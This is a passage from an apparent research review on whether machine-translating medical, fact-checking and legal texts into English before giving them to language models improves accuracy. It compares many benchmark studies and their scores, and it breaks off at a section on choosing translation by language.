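Earlier work from the same Beijing hospital found a much larger benefit from translating. In *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the 600 questions of China's 2021 medical licensing examination. It answered 75.3% correctly in Chinese and 83.5% in English. The gain was 8.8 points on questions about a patient and 7.5 points on the rest, so English helped about as much with recalling facts as with analysing cases.

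Part of this gain may reflect GPT-4o's unusually low score in Chinese, since the team cites another study in which it scored 84.9% on the Chinese licensing examination. Even with the questions in English, GPT-4o scored far below DeepSeek-R1, which answered 96% of the Chinese questions correctly, so a hospital in China would have gained more by changing models than by translating.

The gain was 8 points for GPT-4o (2024) and 1 point for GPT-5 (2025), as one would expect if OpenAI had closed most of the language gap in Chinese, although the two examinations differ. Two other results point the same way. GPT-5 did equally well in Polish and English on the vignettes of Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, a 2026 comparison of 11 models on 150 yes/no questions, reports 93.8% accuracy in Chinese and 95.3%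 in English, with no significant difference.

The gap was still large for the small model that Kim and colleagues tested. Besides the psychiatric notes, they gave it 115 psychiatry questions from the Korean medical licensing examination. It answered 32.2% correctly in Korean and 46.1% after translating the questions into English itself, a gain of 16 questions, but it still got more than half wrong.

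### Open questions in Chinese and English

*A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a Chinese benchmark of 2,069 clinical scenarios, which 32 specialist physicians helped to write. The model has to answer in its own words, whereas in a multiple-choice examination it only has to recognise the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 then grades the answer against the physicians' criteria, such as whether it warns of a dangerous drug interaction.

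To check whether the results depended on the questions being in Chinese, the team had professional medical translators put 210 of them into English and tested six models on both versions. The ranking of the models changed little, with a Spearman correlation of 0.886 (1 would mean an identical order). This figure and the team's other measure of agreement together imply that two pairs of adjacent models swapped places and the other two models kept their ranks.

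A stable ranking is weak evidence about translation, because if every model had lost ten points in English, the order would have been exactly the same. The direction of the changes is more informative, and it was mixed. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not do better in Chinese than in English, although they come from Chinese companies, and o3 did not do better in English. MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, did worse in English but still led the others by about 10%. (Its maker, Medlinker, employs some of the researchers.)

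This differs from RadM-Bench, where every model did worse in English. The human translation may explain the difference, but the test was small and the team set the models to vary their answers from run to run, so modest changes in either direction could be due to chance.

### Five languages, including Thai and Persian

Translation can help more in languages where models are weak. *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems*, a 2026 preprint, reports tests on four clinical tasks in English, Chinese, Malay, Thai and Persian. Performance fell consistently from the high-resource to the low-resource languages.

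| Task | Measure | High-resource score | Low-resource score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering health questions in conversation | HealthBench, a test scored against doctors' criteria | 0.374 | 0.318 |
| Writing radiology reports | Macro-F1, averaged over findings | 0.294 | 0.215 to 0.242 |
| Diagnosing glaucoma, an eye disease | Accuracy | 50.7% | 32.7% |
| Predicting whether an intensive-care patient will need a breathing tube again | Share of clinical values recovered from the record | 100.0% | 48.5% |

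Finding the values in an intensive-care record requires little medical reasoning, so the fall from 100% to 48.5% suggests that the models often failed to understand the text. Translation can fix this kind of failure.

The researchers compared three inference methods, which their abstract names but does not define. In the usual sense of the terms, the methods work as follows:

- **Native-language inference** is direct inference, with the reasoning and the answer also in the patient's language.
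- **English chain-of-thought** leaves the case in the original language but tells the model to reason step by step in English before it answers.
- **Back-translation pivot** translates the case into a stronger language, usually English, runs the task there and translates the answer back.

English chain-of-thought is a middle option between translating the text first and working entirely in the original language, because the model reasons in English but can still consult the original wording. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) describes an advantage across several models for reasoning in English over the local language. It also cautions that machine translation can be unreliable, especially for low-resource languages.

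The abstract's main finding on the three methods is that the pivot "consistently restored performance". The abstract gives no scores, so it is unclear how large the gain was or whether "restored" means that the Thai and Persian results reached the English level. The pivot and English chain-of-thought would both avoid reasoning in Thai, and without scores one can't tell whether translating the text helped beyond that.

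The same researchers then ran a prospective study with 50 new dialogues, and physicians reviewed 150 records. The physicians changed all but two of the records (98.7%). A modification score, which measured how much they changed, averaged 59.0% for "Thai-pivot" records, 50.7% for "English-pivot" and 51.0% for "Chinese-direct". The overall score of 53.6% is the plain average of these three figures, so each route probably produced one record per dialogue.

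The labels suggest that the dialogues were in Chinese and that the model wrote one record directly, one through English and one through Thai. If so, translating a Chinese dialogue into English did not change how much the physicians had to edit, and translating it into Thai added about eight points of editing. If "Thai-pivot" instead means that Thai dialogues were translated, the translation did not bring them up to the level of the other two groups. Neither reading shows that translation reduced editing, so the evidence for the pivot comes from the benchmark tasks.

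The researchers also tested whether perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty, could flag its errors. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the words it reads or writes. As a signal of error, it scored between 0.41 and 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A hospital therefore can't rely on perplexity to reveal when the model has misread a Thai record.

Older results suggest that translation has limits in low-resource languages. On *Multi-OphthaLingua* (2024), a set of matching eye-medicine questions in seven languages, six models of that time, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, did notably worse in languages such as Filipino. Its developers traced the errors to both weak command of the languages and missing medical knowledge. Translating the question into English helps with the first cause but does little for the second.

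### Why the results differ

The studies differ in the language, the translator, the task and the source of the cases, and usually in several of these at once.

| Study | Original text | Translator | What the model had to do | Effect of translating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Chinese hospital histories | DeepSeek-V3 | Name the disease, ideally with organ and cause | Lower for all 10 models |
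| Zhou and colleagues | Chinese practice questions | Specialist, checked by a second | Choose from given options | −4.5 to +1.1 points |
| Wang, Tang and colleagues | Chinese scenarios | Professional medical translators | Answer in its own words | Mixed across 6 models |
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues | Chinese examination | Not stated | Choose from five options | +8.2 points for GPT-4o |
| Kim and colleagues | Korean hospital notes | The same 7B model | Choose from four diagnoses | +15.5 points |
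| *Language-dependent diagnostic safety* | Five languages | Not stated | Four clinical tasks | "Restored" |

The source language matters mainly because models know some languages better than others. Most recent models are strong in Chinese, so translating it into English can help little, and anything lost in translation lowers the score. They are weaker in Thai and Persian, where the gain from translating could outweigh the same loss. Kim and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model was also weak in Korean and did much better in English.

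Translation quality also varied, but the best translator did not produce the biggest gain. The specialists' translation of the radiation oncology questions produced almost no gain, while a 7B model's translation of psychiatric notes raised accuracy by 15.5 points despite its errors. DeepSeek-V3 translates far better than the Korean team's model, but o3 reads Chinese so well that even a good translation may serve it worse than the original.

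RadM-Bench and the Korean notes both came from real patients, but the tasks differed, which probably explains much of the contrast in results. With the Korean notes, the model chose among schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression and anxiety. The right answer was among its first two choices about 90% of the time in either language, so translation mostly improved the order of the two. In RadM-Bench, the model had no options to choose from, and a vague answer earned fewer points than an exact one. Translating a specific term into a general one can therefore lower the score in RadM-Bench without affecting a choice among four broad diagnoses.

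The amount of text matters for the same reason. A short history has fewer overlapping clues, so losing one is more likely to change the diagnosis. The median Chinese history was 76 words long, while the Korean team left out any note shorter than 300 tokens.

Some texts make the diagnosis clear in any language. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Interpreting MRI Reports and Recommending Treatment* (2025) tested three chatbots on 35 German MRI reports, and on English versions of them, for patients with a vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance. GPT correctly diagnosed 34 in both languages. Gemini correctly diagnosed 31 in German and 33 in English, and Bing 30 and 33, but neither difference was significant. The models already diagnosed about nine in ten reports correctly in German, so 35 reports are too few to show a modest benefit or harm from translation.

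The source of the cases is the hardest factor to judge. A history that a Chinese doctor typed for a colleague contains local shorthand that an examination question does not, and a translator can easily get it wrong. Many multilingual medical tests, including *HealMed* (2026), consist of questions translated from English, so they can make translating into English look better than it is. The five-language abstract describes its tasks as real-world clinical ones but does not explain how the researchers obtained the same tasks in Malay, Thai and Persian.

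None of these teams changed one factor while holding the others fixed. The most useful next step would be a small experiment that does. Wu and colleagues have released their Chinese cases and evaluation code, so a radiologist could translate a sample of the histories by hand and run the same models on them. If o3's score returned to 0.59 or rose above it, DeepSeek-V3's translation would have caused the drop. If it stayed near 0.40, the cause would more likely be that o3 uses its medical knowledge better when the case is in Chinese.

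## How the origin of a test can favour translation

Developers often build a multilingual test by translating an English one, so that the same questions exist in every language. Translating these questions back into English moves them towards their original wording. This can make translation look more helpful than it would be for a hospital report written in Dutch or Hausa, which has no English original.

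### A round trip through Dutch

Suppose that an examiner writes a question in English, a test developer translates it into Dutch, and a researcher studying pre-translation has a machine translate the Dutch into English. (All the texts in this example are invented.)

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| English original | A 58-year-old man with a history of alcohol abuse is vomiting bright red blood. His blood pressure is 84/50. What is the next best step? |
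| Dutch test item | Een 58-jarige man met een voorgeschiedenis van alcoholmisbruik braakt helderrood bloed. Zijn bloeddruk is 84/50. Wat is de volgende beste stap? |
| Translation back into English | A 58-year-old man with a history of alcohol abuse is vomiting bright red blood. His blood pressure is 84/50. What is the next best step? |

The final English text matches the original because the Dutch follows the English phrase by phrase. A Dutch examiner would probably not write "de volgende beste stap", but it translates directly back into "the next best step", a stock phrase in American medical exams. The awkward wording can cause errors when a model reads the Dutch, but translating it back into English removes the problem.

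A Dutch doctor might describe the same patient as "58 jr, VG C2-abusus, nu hematemesis, RR 84/50". "C2" is medical slang for alcohol, from its chemical formula, and "RR" means blood pressure. A translator that copies both abbreviations produces "C2 abuse" and "RR 84/50", but "RR" in English notes usually means respiratory rate.

The model's training data may also include the English original and its answer. The model would then recognise the question more easily in English than in Dutch, and could supply from memory a detail that the Dutch version had lost. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because the detail comes from the model's training, not from the text.

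The effect on the result can be large. Say that a model loses g points because it is weaker in Dutch than in English, and a further a points because the Dutch test items are awkward or wrong. The round trip loses r points compared with the English original, while translating a real Dutch text loses b points. Then:

- on the translated test, net effect = g + a − r
- on real Dutch text, net effect = g − b

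With the same model and translator, if g = 5, a = 3, r = 1 and b = 6, translating appears to gain 7 points on the test but loses 1 point on real text.

Part of b may come from style. Text first written in English reads naturally when translation restores its original wording, but a translation of text first written in another language may not. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate Chinese users' writing requests into English at controlled levels of fluency, and gave a sample of the results to 34 models. Raising one aspect of the English, such as its vocabulary, by one point on a four-point scale improved the answers by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They deliberately made some translations poor, so the effect is probably small for a good translator.

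### Errors in translated tests

Even recent models make mistakes when they translate a test out of English. For *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering*, GPT-5.4 translated 10,363 questions into Swedish. An elaborate checking process then corrected 1,063 of them and found errors it could not resolve in another 624, so about one question in six had a problem. The team left those 624 out of its results.

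On the remaining questions, small open models lost up to 12.4 points in Swedish when they answered without reasoning first, but no model lost more than 2.7 points when it reasoned. Someone who tested only answers given without reasoning would see far more reason to translate.

*HealMed*, released in August 2026, shows how much the quality of a test's translation can matter. Its 1,000 medical items exist in English and eight other languages. Machines translated the items, and two medical experts fluent in both languages then checked and revised each translation. The team kept both the machine translations and the revised ones, so it could run the same 14 models on each.

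Replacing the machine translations with the reviewed ones shifted scores on the multiple-choice and sentence-pair tasks by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. The shifts were smaller in all the higher-resource languages. These are averages of absolute changes, so they don't show whether scores rose or fell overall. The few changes that the team reports with a direction for these tasks are increases, such as 3.4 points on Chinese pairs of clinical sentences.

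Scores on open-ended questions were lower with the reviewed version in 18 of 24 language-dataset combinations, though never by more than 0.15 on a five-point scale. The team suspects that GPT-5.5, which graded the answers, favoured the literal wording of machine translation.

English served as a control because its questions needed no translation. Its average shift was 0.2 points, but this figure is not comparable with the others because it keeps the plus and minus signs, so rises and falls cancel out. An average that ignored the signs would almost certainly be larger. Each set had only 75 or 150 questions, and each model answered every question once, with some randomness. On a set of 75, one answer changes the score by 1.3 points.

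The Zulu scores also seem very noisy. They moved the most, even though the reviewers changed only 1.1% of the words in Zulu, compared with 9.1% in Thai. One changed word can determine whether a model answers a question correctly, but several models were so weak in Zulu that they were probably guessing, and guesses differ from run to run.

HealMed did not translate anything back into English, so its results concern the language gap, not the net effect of translating. If a machine writes a Zulu question badly, the model looks weaker in Zulu than it is, and translating looks more useful. The results show that a test's wording can distort the gap by several points, but not that it always makes the gap look bigger.

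The five proprietary models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were by far the most consistent across languages. Their average accuracy was only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six higher-resource languages. They scored between 79.0% and 84.0% in those three languages, where no other model scored above 60.0%. Translation can do little to improve the accuracy of models like these, even on a test that favours it.

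The gap for open models was often very large. On one set of exam questions, Qwen2.5 72B answered 80.0% correctly in English and 9.3% in Zulu. That is worse than guessing, so the model probably often failed to give the single-letter reply that the Zulu instructions required. Translating the input could also fix this, but so might putting English instructions above the Zulu question.

Careful review doesn't make a translated test resemble real records, either. A Thai clinician told the HealMed team that doctors there keep many technical terms in English because no authoritative Thai version exists. A translator has fewer terms to get wrong in such notes than in a question written fully in Thai. In other languages, local abbreviations can make real notes harder to translate than test questions.

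### Questions from the place itself

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 questions in 14 languages about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions. Answering one may require knowing about a local festival, a visa rule or the meaning of a gift. Annotators wrote some of the questions from their own experience. GPT-4o drafted others from websites and earlier datasets, and people then checked those drafts.

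GPT-4o also translated the questions into English, and reviewers checked the translations. Lin and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, on both versions. It answered 44.48% of the questions correctly in the original languages and 36.40% in English, a fall of 8.08 points, or about 211 questions.

They suggest that the original language carries cultural context that translation dilutes. This makes sense because their questions leave out the country so that the model has to infer it. For example, a question in Chinese about which flowers to give at a festival in late August points to China, but the same question in English could be about any country.

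Web search may explain the fall just as well. Without search, the same model scored 37.89% in the original languages. If the English questions led the model to search in English and miss the local pages, it would have scored about as low as it did. Running both versions without search would distinguish between the two explanations, but Lin and colleagues report the comparison for only one setting.

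The questions are also less native than they appear. The annotators for Korean, Spanish, Japanese and English were Chinese speakers who had studied the language for years, and some of the web material was Chinese text that GPT-4o had translated into the local language.

Other teams compared native questions with careful human translations:

- Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, had native speakers write 500 questions in each of 31 languages about locally known people and places, based on popular Wikipedia pages. Translators put the 30 non-English sets into English.
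- Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025), in *MultiNRC*, collected difficult reasoning questions in French, Spanish and Chinese. Native speakers fluent in English translated those about traditions and those involving maths, such as sums with local units or calendars.
- Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues (2024), in *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer*, used Poland's final examination for medical graduates. The examination centre's own experts translate it into English for foreign candidates.

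| Test | Model | Score in English minus score in original language |
|---|---|---|
| CulturALL | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | −8.1 |
| MultiLoKo | Llama 3.1 405B | −6.4 |
| MultiLoKo | GPT-4o | −3.1 |
| MultiLoKo | Mixtral 8x22B | +2.2 |
| MultiNRC, traditions | Average of 14 models | French −5.0, Spanish +3.5, Chinese +1.4 |
| MultiNRC, maths | Average of 14 models | French +1.0, Spanish +19.1, Chinese +12.5 |
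| Polish medical examination | Llama 3.1 8B | +13.4 |
| Polish medical examination | Llama 3.1 70B | +1.7 |

Translation into English can also help on tests that were not first written in English. Llama 3.1 8B passed one of the 13 Polish examinations in Polish and all 13 in English, although the examinations had no English original. But the gain almost vanished with the larger model, and GPT-4o did better in Polish. This fits the results for the Korean psychiatric notes and the African-language requests, where translation helped models that read the language poorly. It also fits RadM-Bench, a native-source test on which translation lowered every score.

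A question's topic also matters. On MultiLoKo, most models answered questions about local subjects, such as a singer or radio station, better in the local language than in English. The scoring may explain part of this advantage, because it accepted only exact answers and chat models often broke the answer format in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke it so badly that Hupkes and Bogoychev left it out of this comparison. But a version of Llama 3.1 405B without chat training had the largest advantage, even though it followed the format well.

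Many individual answers also changed in ways the averages don't show. When a model got a question right in at least one of the two languages, it got it right in both less than half the time, even for the best models. The effect also varied by language. When Hupkes and Bogoychev ranked the languages by average score, Bengali rose from 26th place to 4th once the questions were in English, which suggests that models knew the answers but read Bengali badly.

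The large gains on MultiNRC's maths questions should be read with more caution. Fabbri and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five leading models got it wrong in the original language, and they didn't apply this filter to the English version. Some questions may have passed the filter because their original wording confused the models, and those would look easier in English. The filter can't fully explain the gains, since the questions about traditions passed it too and gained nothing on average. Fabbri and colleagues think that models recall the facts needed for the maths, such as a local unit's size, more reliably in English.

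### Do native-source tests measure something else?

The English-Swedish team points out that most Swedish medical tests have no English version, so scores on them "mix the effect of language with differences in topic, difficulty, and style". A model might score lower on a Swedish exam than on an American one because the Swedish exam is harder.

MultiLoKo shows that the difference can be large. It also translated its English questions into the other 30 languages and compared scores on these with scores on the local questions. GPT-4o's two scores differed by up to 22 points in a single language, with the local questions sometimes scoring higher and sometimes lower. Because the questions differ, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to language.

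The objection holds for comparisons between tests, but not for the net effect, which compares a text with its own translation. The Polish question and its English version have the same topic and difficulty. The English-Swedish study needed English originals because it was measuring the language gap.

Difficulty can still affect how large the net effect looks. If a model answers nearly every question correctly in Dutch, translation can hardly help, and if the questions are too hard, the model will score poorly in both languages. Content also matters. Questions about local singers require local knowledge, but most of what a radiologist describes is the same in Rotterdam as in Boston, so the losses on CulturALL and MultiLoKo probably overstate how much translation hurts in medicine, except where the answer depends on national guidelines or local terms.

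### A fairer comparison

To separate the effects, a researcher could start with texts that professionals wrote in their own language and give the same models three versions:

1. the original text (score N);
2. an English translation by a human specialist (score H);
3. an English translation by a machine (score M).

When a specialist's translation takes the place of an English original, the language gap is H − N, the translation loss is H − M, and the net effect is M − N. If M is lower than N but H is higher than N, a better translator would make translation worthwhile. If even H is lower than N, the model works better from the non-English original, and improving the translator won't help much.

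The specialist should not see the correct answers or add explanations, because either could make the English version easier. The instructions should be the same for all three versions, and nobody should choose texts by how badly models did on one version. Using unpublished texts would prevent models from answering from memory.

The test also has to be large. If a model is right on one version and wrong on the other for a share d of n items, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

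1.96 × √(d / n)

With d = 15%, the margin is 8.8 points for 75 items, 3.4 points for 500 and 1.7 points for 2,000. Many differences that matter to a hospital are only a few points.

MultiLoKo comes closest to this design. It provides the local questions with both human and Google translations into English, and tests 11 models. Every model scored lower on average with machine translations than with human ones, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. But the paper does not state whether this comparison used translations into or out of English, and only translations into English would give the translation loss. The questions are also short and about general knowledge.

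No study appears to have tested the same specialised items in the original language, a human translation and a machine translation. The Polish examination and the Chinese radiation oncology questions have a human translation but no machine translation, and RadM-Bench has a machine translation but no human one. Yao and colleagues used both kinds of translation, but on different sets of short requests.

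The comparison would be easiest to complete for the Polish examination, since anyone could machine-translate the Polish questions and run current models on all three versions. However, the questions are public, and models may have seen them in either language. They are also written in full sentences, so the result would show little about how a translator handles shorthand such as "C2-abusus".

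## Fact-checking, law and finance

Few studies outside medicine have given a model the same specialised text both in its original language and in English. There appear to be three in fact-checking, three in law and none in finance. In most of them, as in the clinical studies, translation helped models that read the language badly and did much less for the others. However, some of the gains depend a good deal on how the researchers scored the answers.

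### False claims in Romanian and Greek

Shah used claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, 190 in each language. The model received each claim with the fact-checkers' article, from which GPT-4o mini had removed any sentence that revealed the verdict. It then classified the claim as "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". GPT-4o mini also translated the Romanian and Greek claims into English.

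| Model | Language | English claims | Translated | Original | Language gap | Translation loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Romanian | 80.00 | 50.53 | 17.89 | 62.1 | 29.5 | +32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Greek | 80.00 | 64.21 | 24.74 | 55.3 | 15.8 | +39.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Romanian | 58.42 | 42.63 | 34.21 | 24.2 | 15.8 | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Greek | 58.42 | 51.05 | 46.84 | 11.6 | 7.4 | +4.2 |

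The gaps and losses are only rough, because the English claims are not the same claims as the Romanian and Greek ones. Qwen gained much less than Llama from the same translations. It had less to gain, because it did better than Llama on the Romanian and Greek originals and worse on the English claims.

Even the net effect is hard to interpret, because none of the claims was true and fact-checkers had refuted most of them. The score therefore largely reflects how often a model answers "refuted". Always giving that answer would have beaten both models in English, Greek and Romanian. After translation, Llama's score on the Romanian claims rose from 34 to 96 out of 190. Part of that rise may occur only because Llama is more likely to call a claim false when it reads English, which would not help on a set that included true claims.

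Translation improved the models' explanations less than their verdicts. DeepSeek R1 rated Llama's explanations out of 25 across five criteria, with averages of 12.8 for the Romanian claims, 14.6 for the translated ones and 19.0 for the English ones. Translation closed about half of the apparent gap in verdicts but less than a third of the gap in explanations. The rating for logic rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.6 in English. By the ratings of GPT-4.1, the second judge, translation also closed less than a third of the gap between Romanian and English explanations.

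It is also unclear whether GPT-4o mini translated the articles or only the claims. This matters because small changes to the evidence can greatly reduce accuracy. Llama's accuracy fell from 80.00% to 55.79% when Shah deleted some of the sentences most relevant to the English claims, and to 22.11% when Shah instead changed details in such sentences. Shah chose those changes to mislead, and a translator's mistakes would usually do less harm, but the result suggests that a wrong detail in a translation is worse than a missing one.

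### Claims judged from memory

An older experiment gave a very different result for the same Llama model. In *A Comparative Study of Translation Bias and Accuracy*, Singhal, Shao and colleagues (2024) tested six language models on 600 claims from each of five language families. The models chose one of five verdicts, from "true" to "false", without any evidence. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost when it first translated the claims into English itself.

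| Model | Romance | Slavic | Turkic | Indo-Aryan | Georgian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.8 | −0.7 | −1.5 | +5.0 | +17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | −5.3 | −11.8 | +2.8 | −0.5 | +16.7 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −5.3 | −9.0 | −1.0 | +14.7 | +12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12.3 | −10.3 | −7.8 | −3.7 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −8.3 | −8.2 | −1.8 | +0.5 | +9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −9.3 | −15.3 | −0.8 | −3.5 | +23.0 |

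Translation lowered every model's score in the Romance and Slavic languages and raised it in Georgian. Google Translate produced the same pattern in those three groups. The Indo-Aryan results are less reliable because two of the published rows duplicate others. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has identical figures for the original Indo-Aryan claims and for English.

The Georgian gains are poor evidence for translation. The Georgian claims were spread evenly over the five verdicts, so guessing would get 20% right. On the original claims, the models scored from 0% (Llama 405B) to 9%. Scores so far below chance suggest a fault in the test, perhaps in how the scoring program handled Georgian answers. After translation, the scores rose to between 12% and 23%, which is still no better than guessing.

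Translation into English lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 12 points on Romance languages in Singhal and colleagues' study, but raised it by 33 points on Romanian, also a Romance language, in Shah's. One reason for the difference is that Singhal and colleagues used French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, which have far more training text than Romanian. Llama also failed to give a usable verdict on 312 of the 600 claims it had translated, up from 85 on the originals, which probably explains most of the 12-point drop.

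The tasks also differed. Shah's models had an article to read, so understanding the language mattered a lot. A model that has to judge a French claim from memory may do better with the French wording, because the news reports and fact-checks it learned from were probably in French.

### Matching posts to earlier fact-checks

Fact-checkers often encounter claims that colleagues elsewhere have already checked. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, asked seven open models whether an existing fact-check was relevant to a social media post. Real users wrote the posts, so this is a native-source test. In half of the 16,000 pairs, the post and the fact-check were in the same language, and these pairs covered 20 languages. The team ran four kinds of prompt on both the originals and Google's English translations.

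For each version, the table gives the average F1 over the four prompts, calculated from the published scores, and then the F1 with that version's best prompt.

| Model | Average, original → English | Best prompt, original → English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 → 68.9 | 70.9 → 76.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.4 → 70.6 | 73.0 → 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4 → 74.5 | 80.7 → 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7 → 75.6 | 75.9 → 78.3 |
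| Qwen2.5 72B | 73.4 → 76.1 | 81.7 → 82.0 |
| Command R+ | 75.9 → 77.2 | 83.2 → 81.9 |
| Mistral Large | 77.0 → 78.9 | 82.5 → 81.6 |

Translation raised every model's average score across prompts. But with the best prompts, only Llama 3.1 8B gained more than 2.5 points, and the two models that scored highest on the original texts did slightly worse in English. Much of the average gain therefore came from weaker prompts, which people would reject after testing. The two Llama models had the largest gains, about 16 points each, with a prompt containing solved examples that had lowered their scores on the original texts.

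Even when all the posts had been translated into English, the models did better on posts from some languages than from others. Vykopal and colleagues conclude that the posts differ in difficulty, which is another reason to distrust a language gap calculated from different texts in each language.

### Legal terms and the rules behind them

A legal term gets its meaning from one country's statutes and courts. The nearest English word may refer to a different rule in English or American law, or there may be no close equivalent. Radiology has a few such local terms, like the Dutch "splinterinfarcten", but national tax or land law can be full of them.

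In *TW-LegalBench*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) found that changing legal terms can affect a model's performance even when the text stays in Chinese. They collected multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's official examinations, which use traditional characters, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 convert the 2024 questions into the simplified Chinese of the mainland. Claude tended to replace formal legal terms with everyday ones. GPT-4o then did better on questions about estate and gift tax but markedly worse on those about business income tax assessment and land rights.

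Claude also translated the 2024 questions into English, using an official glossary of court vocabulary to keep the terms consistent. GPT-4o's overall accuracy stayed close to the 66% it scored in Chinese. Its accuracy rose on questions about the law that requires public servants to declare their property, which draws heavily on American ethics legislation and so has exact English terms. It fell on questions about tax, border control, labour disputes and disability rights, where the answer often depends on a numerical threshold set by Taiwanese law.

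GPT-4o may have been less likely to recall the Taiwanese threshold when the question was in English, much as GPT-5 applied international guidelines to Chinese radiotherapy questions. Mistranslation is not the obvious cause, because a translator can easily copy a number. Some of these changes may also be due to chance, since Chen and colleagues give no scores for individual laws and many laws had only a few questions.

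Some questions are hard in any language because they depend on a rule they don't state, and translating them into English doesn't supply it. In one, a widowed parent gives one son 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and the other 1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving 3 million. Taiwan's Civil Code treats the gift for the business as an advance on the inheritance, but not the gift for study. The estate to divide is therefore 4.5 million, and the son who studied abroad receives 2.25 million. None of the 13 models gave this answer when asked in the original Chinese, and 11 split the 3 million equally.

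### Laws that already exist in English

Translation did better where the law itself has an official English text. In *Realistic Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Legal Topic Classification*, Xenouleas, Tsoukara and colleagues (2022) worked with European Union laws, which the EU publishes in all its official languages. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual model of the BERT generation, to assign topics to laws using only English examples. They then tested it on the same 5,000 laws in English, in three other languages, and in machine translations from those languages into English. The scores are the percentage of top-ranked topics that were correct.

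| Language | English original | Translated | Original language | Language gap | Translation loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 68.8 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 | +1.1 |
| French | 68.8 | 68.7 | 60.6 | 8.2 | 0.1 | +8.1 |
| Greek | 68.8 | 67.2 | 48.1 | 20.7 | 1.6 | +19.1 |

Every column covers the same laws, so the gap and the loss are exact here, unlike in the fact-checking study. Scores were slightly higher on the translated Greek laws than on the Greek originals (64.9, from a version of XLM-R trained on Greek examples). Translating the English training examples into each language instead, and classifying the laws in their original language, worked equally well on average.

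However, these conditions are easy for a translator, because every term of EU law has an official English version and a slightly wrong term rarely changes the topic of a whole law. The result is also old, and a current language model would need no training examples to read Greek.

Bangladesh is a similar case, because much of its law dates from British rule. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on 199 questions from the country's Bar Council examinations, in the original Bangla and in machine-translated English. A search program added five sections of law to each question. The examinations cover six statutes from 1860 to 1908, and the English text comes from the government's website.

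All six models did better in English, by 7 to 19 points. The gains rose to 12 to 30 points when a model had to pick the right answer in all four possible arrangements of the options, which makes success by guessing very unlikely. By that measure, Qwen3.5-4B rose from 28.6% to 50.8%. The models also did better in English without any sections of law in the prompt, so the better legal text cannot fully explain the gains.

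No lawyer checked the translations, although removing the questions that a second model had flagged as doubtful changed the results by at most 2.1 points. The largest of the six models has only a few billion parameters, and stronger models would probably gain less from translation. The examination questions were not translated from English, but the statutes they cover were first written in English, so translating a question brings it closer to the language of the statutes, which would not be true of, say, Dutch tax law.

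Court judgments are probably harder to translate than exam questions. Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues (2025), in *ALARB*, decided against translating Saudi commercial court cases whole because they had seen translation degrade legal texts. Instead, they left 100 cases in Arabic and told two models to reason and give their verdicts in English. Google's Gemma 3 12B got 39% of verdicts fully correct this way, compared with 29.6% when it reasoned in Arabic, while GPT-4o's share barely changed (45% and 46%).

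The Arabic figures come from the full test set of 1,329 cases, not from the same 100. With only 100 cases, the margin of error on Gemma's 39% is nearly 10 points, about as large as the gain.

Other legal tests compare languages using different questions for each. On *LEXam*, a 2025 collection of law exams, Gemini answered 75.2% of the English questions correctly and 64.9% of the German ones. This gap doesn't show that translating the German questions would help, because they may be harder or depend more on national law.

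### Finance

No published study seems to have compared original and translated financial documents on the same task. *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) comes closest, with a pilot of 50 questions about the annual reports of American companies. Accuracy differed by only 5.8 points between the best and worst languages, and Hindi, the weakest language in the same project's general-knowledge test, had the highest accuracy. But American companies file these reports in English, so the pilot gives little evidence about reports written in Greek or Japanese.

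*MultiFinBen* (2025) contains company disclosures and news written in English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and Greek. A researcher could run a proper test by translating the non-English texts and giving both versions to the same models. Translation may work better on company accounts than on national law, because companies in many countries follow the same international accounting standards, which have an official English text. Tax notes and local regulations would probably cause the same problems as the Taiwanese statutes.

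## Choosing by language, by input and by part of the prompt

A public service that works in ten languages can translate some languages and not others, translate only the inputs that a model seems to misread, or translate only part of each prompt. Researchers have mostly tested these options on exam questions and other short texts, so the results are a weaker guide to long clinical records.

### By language

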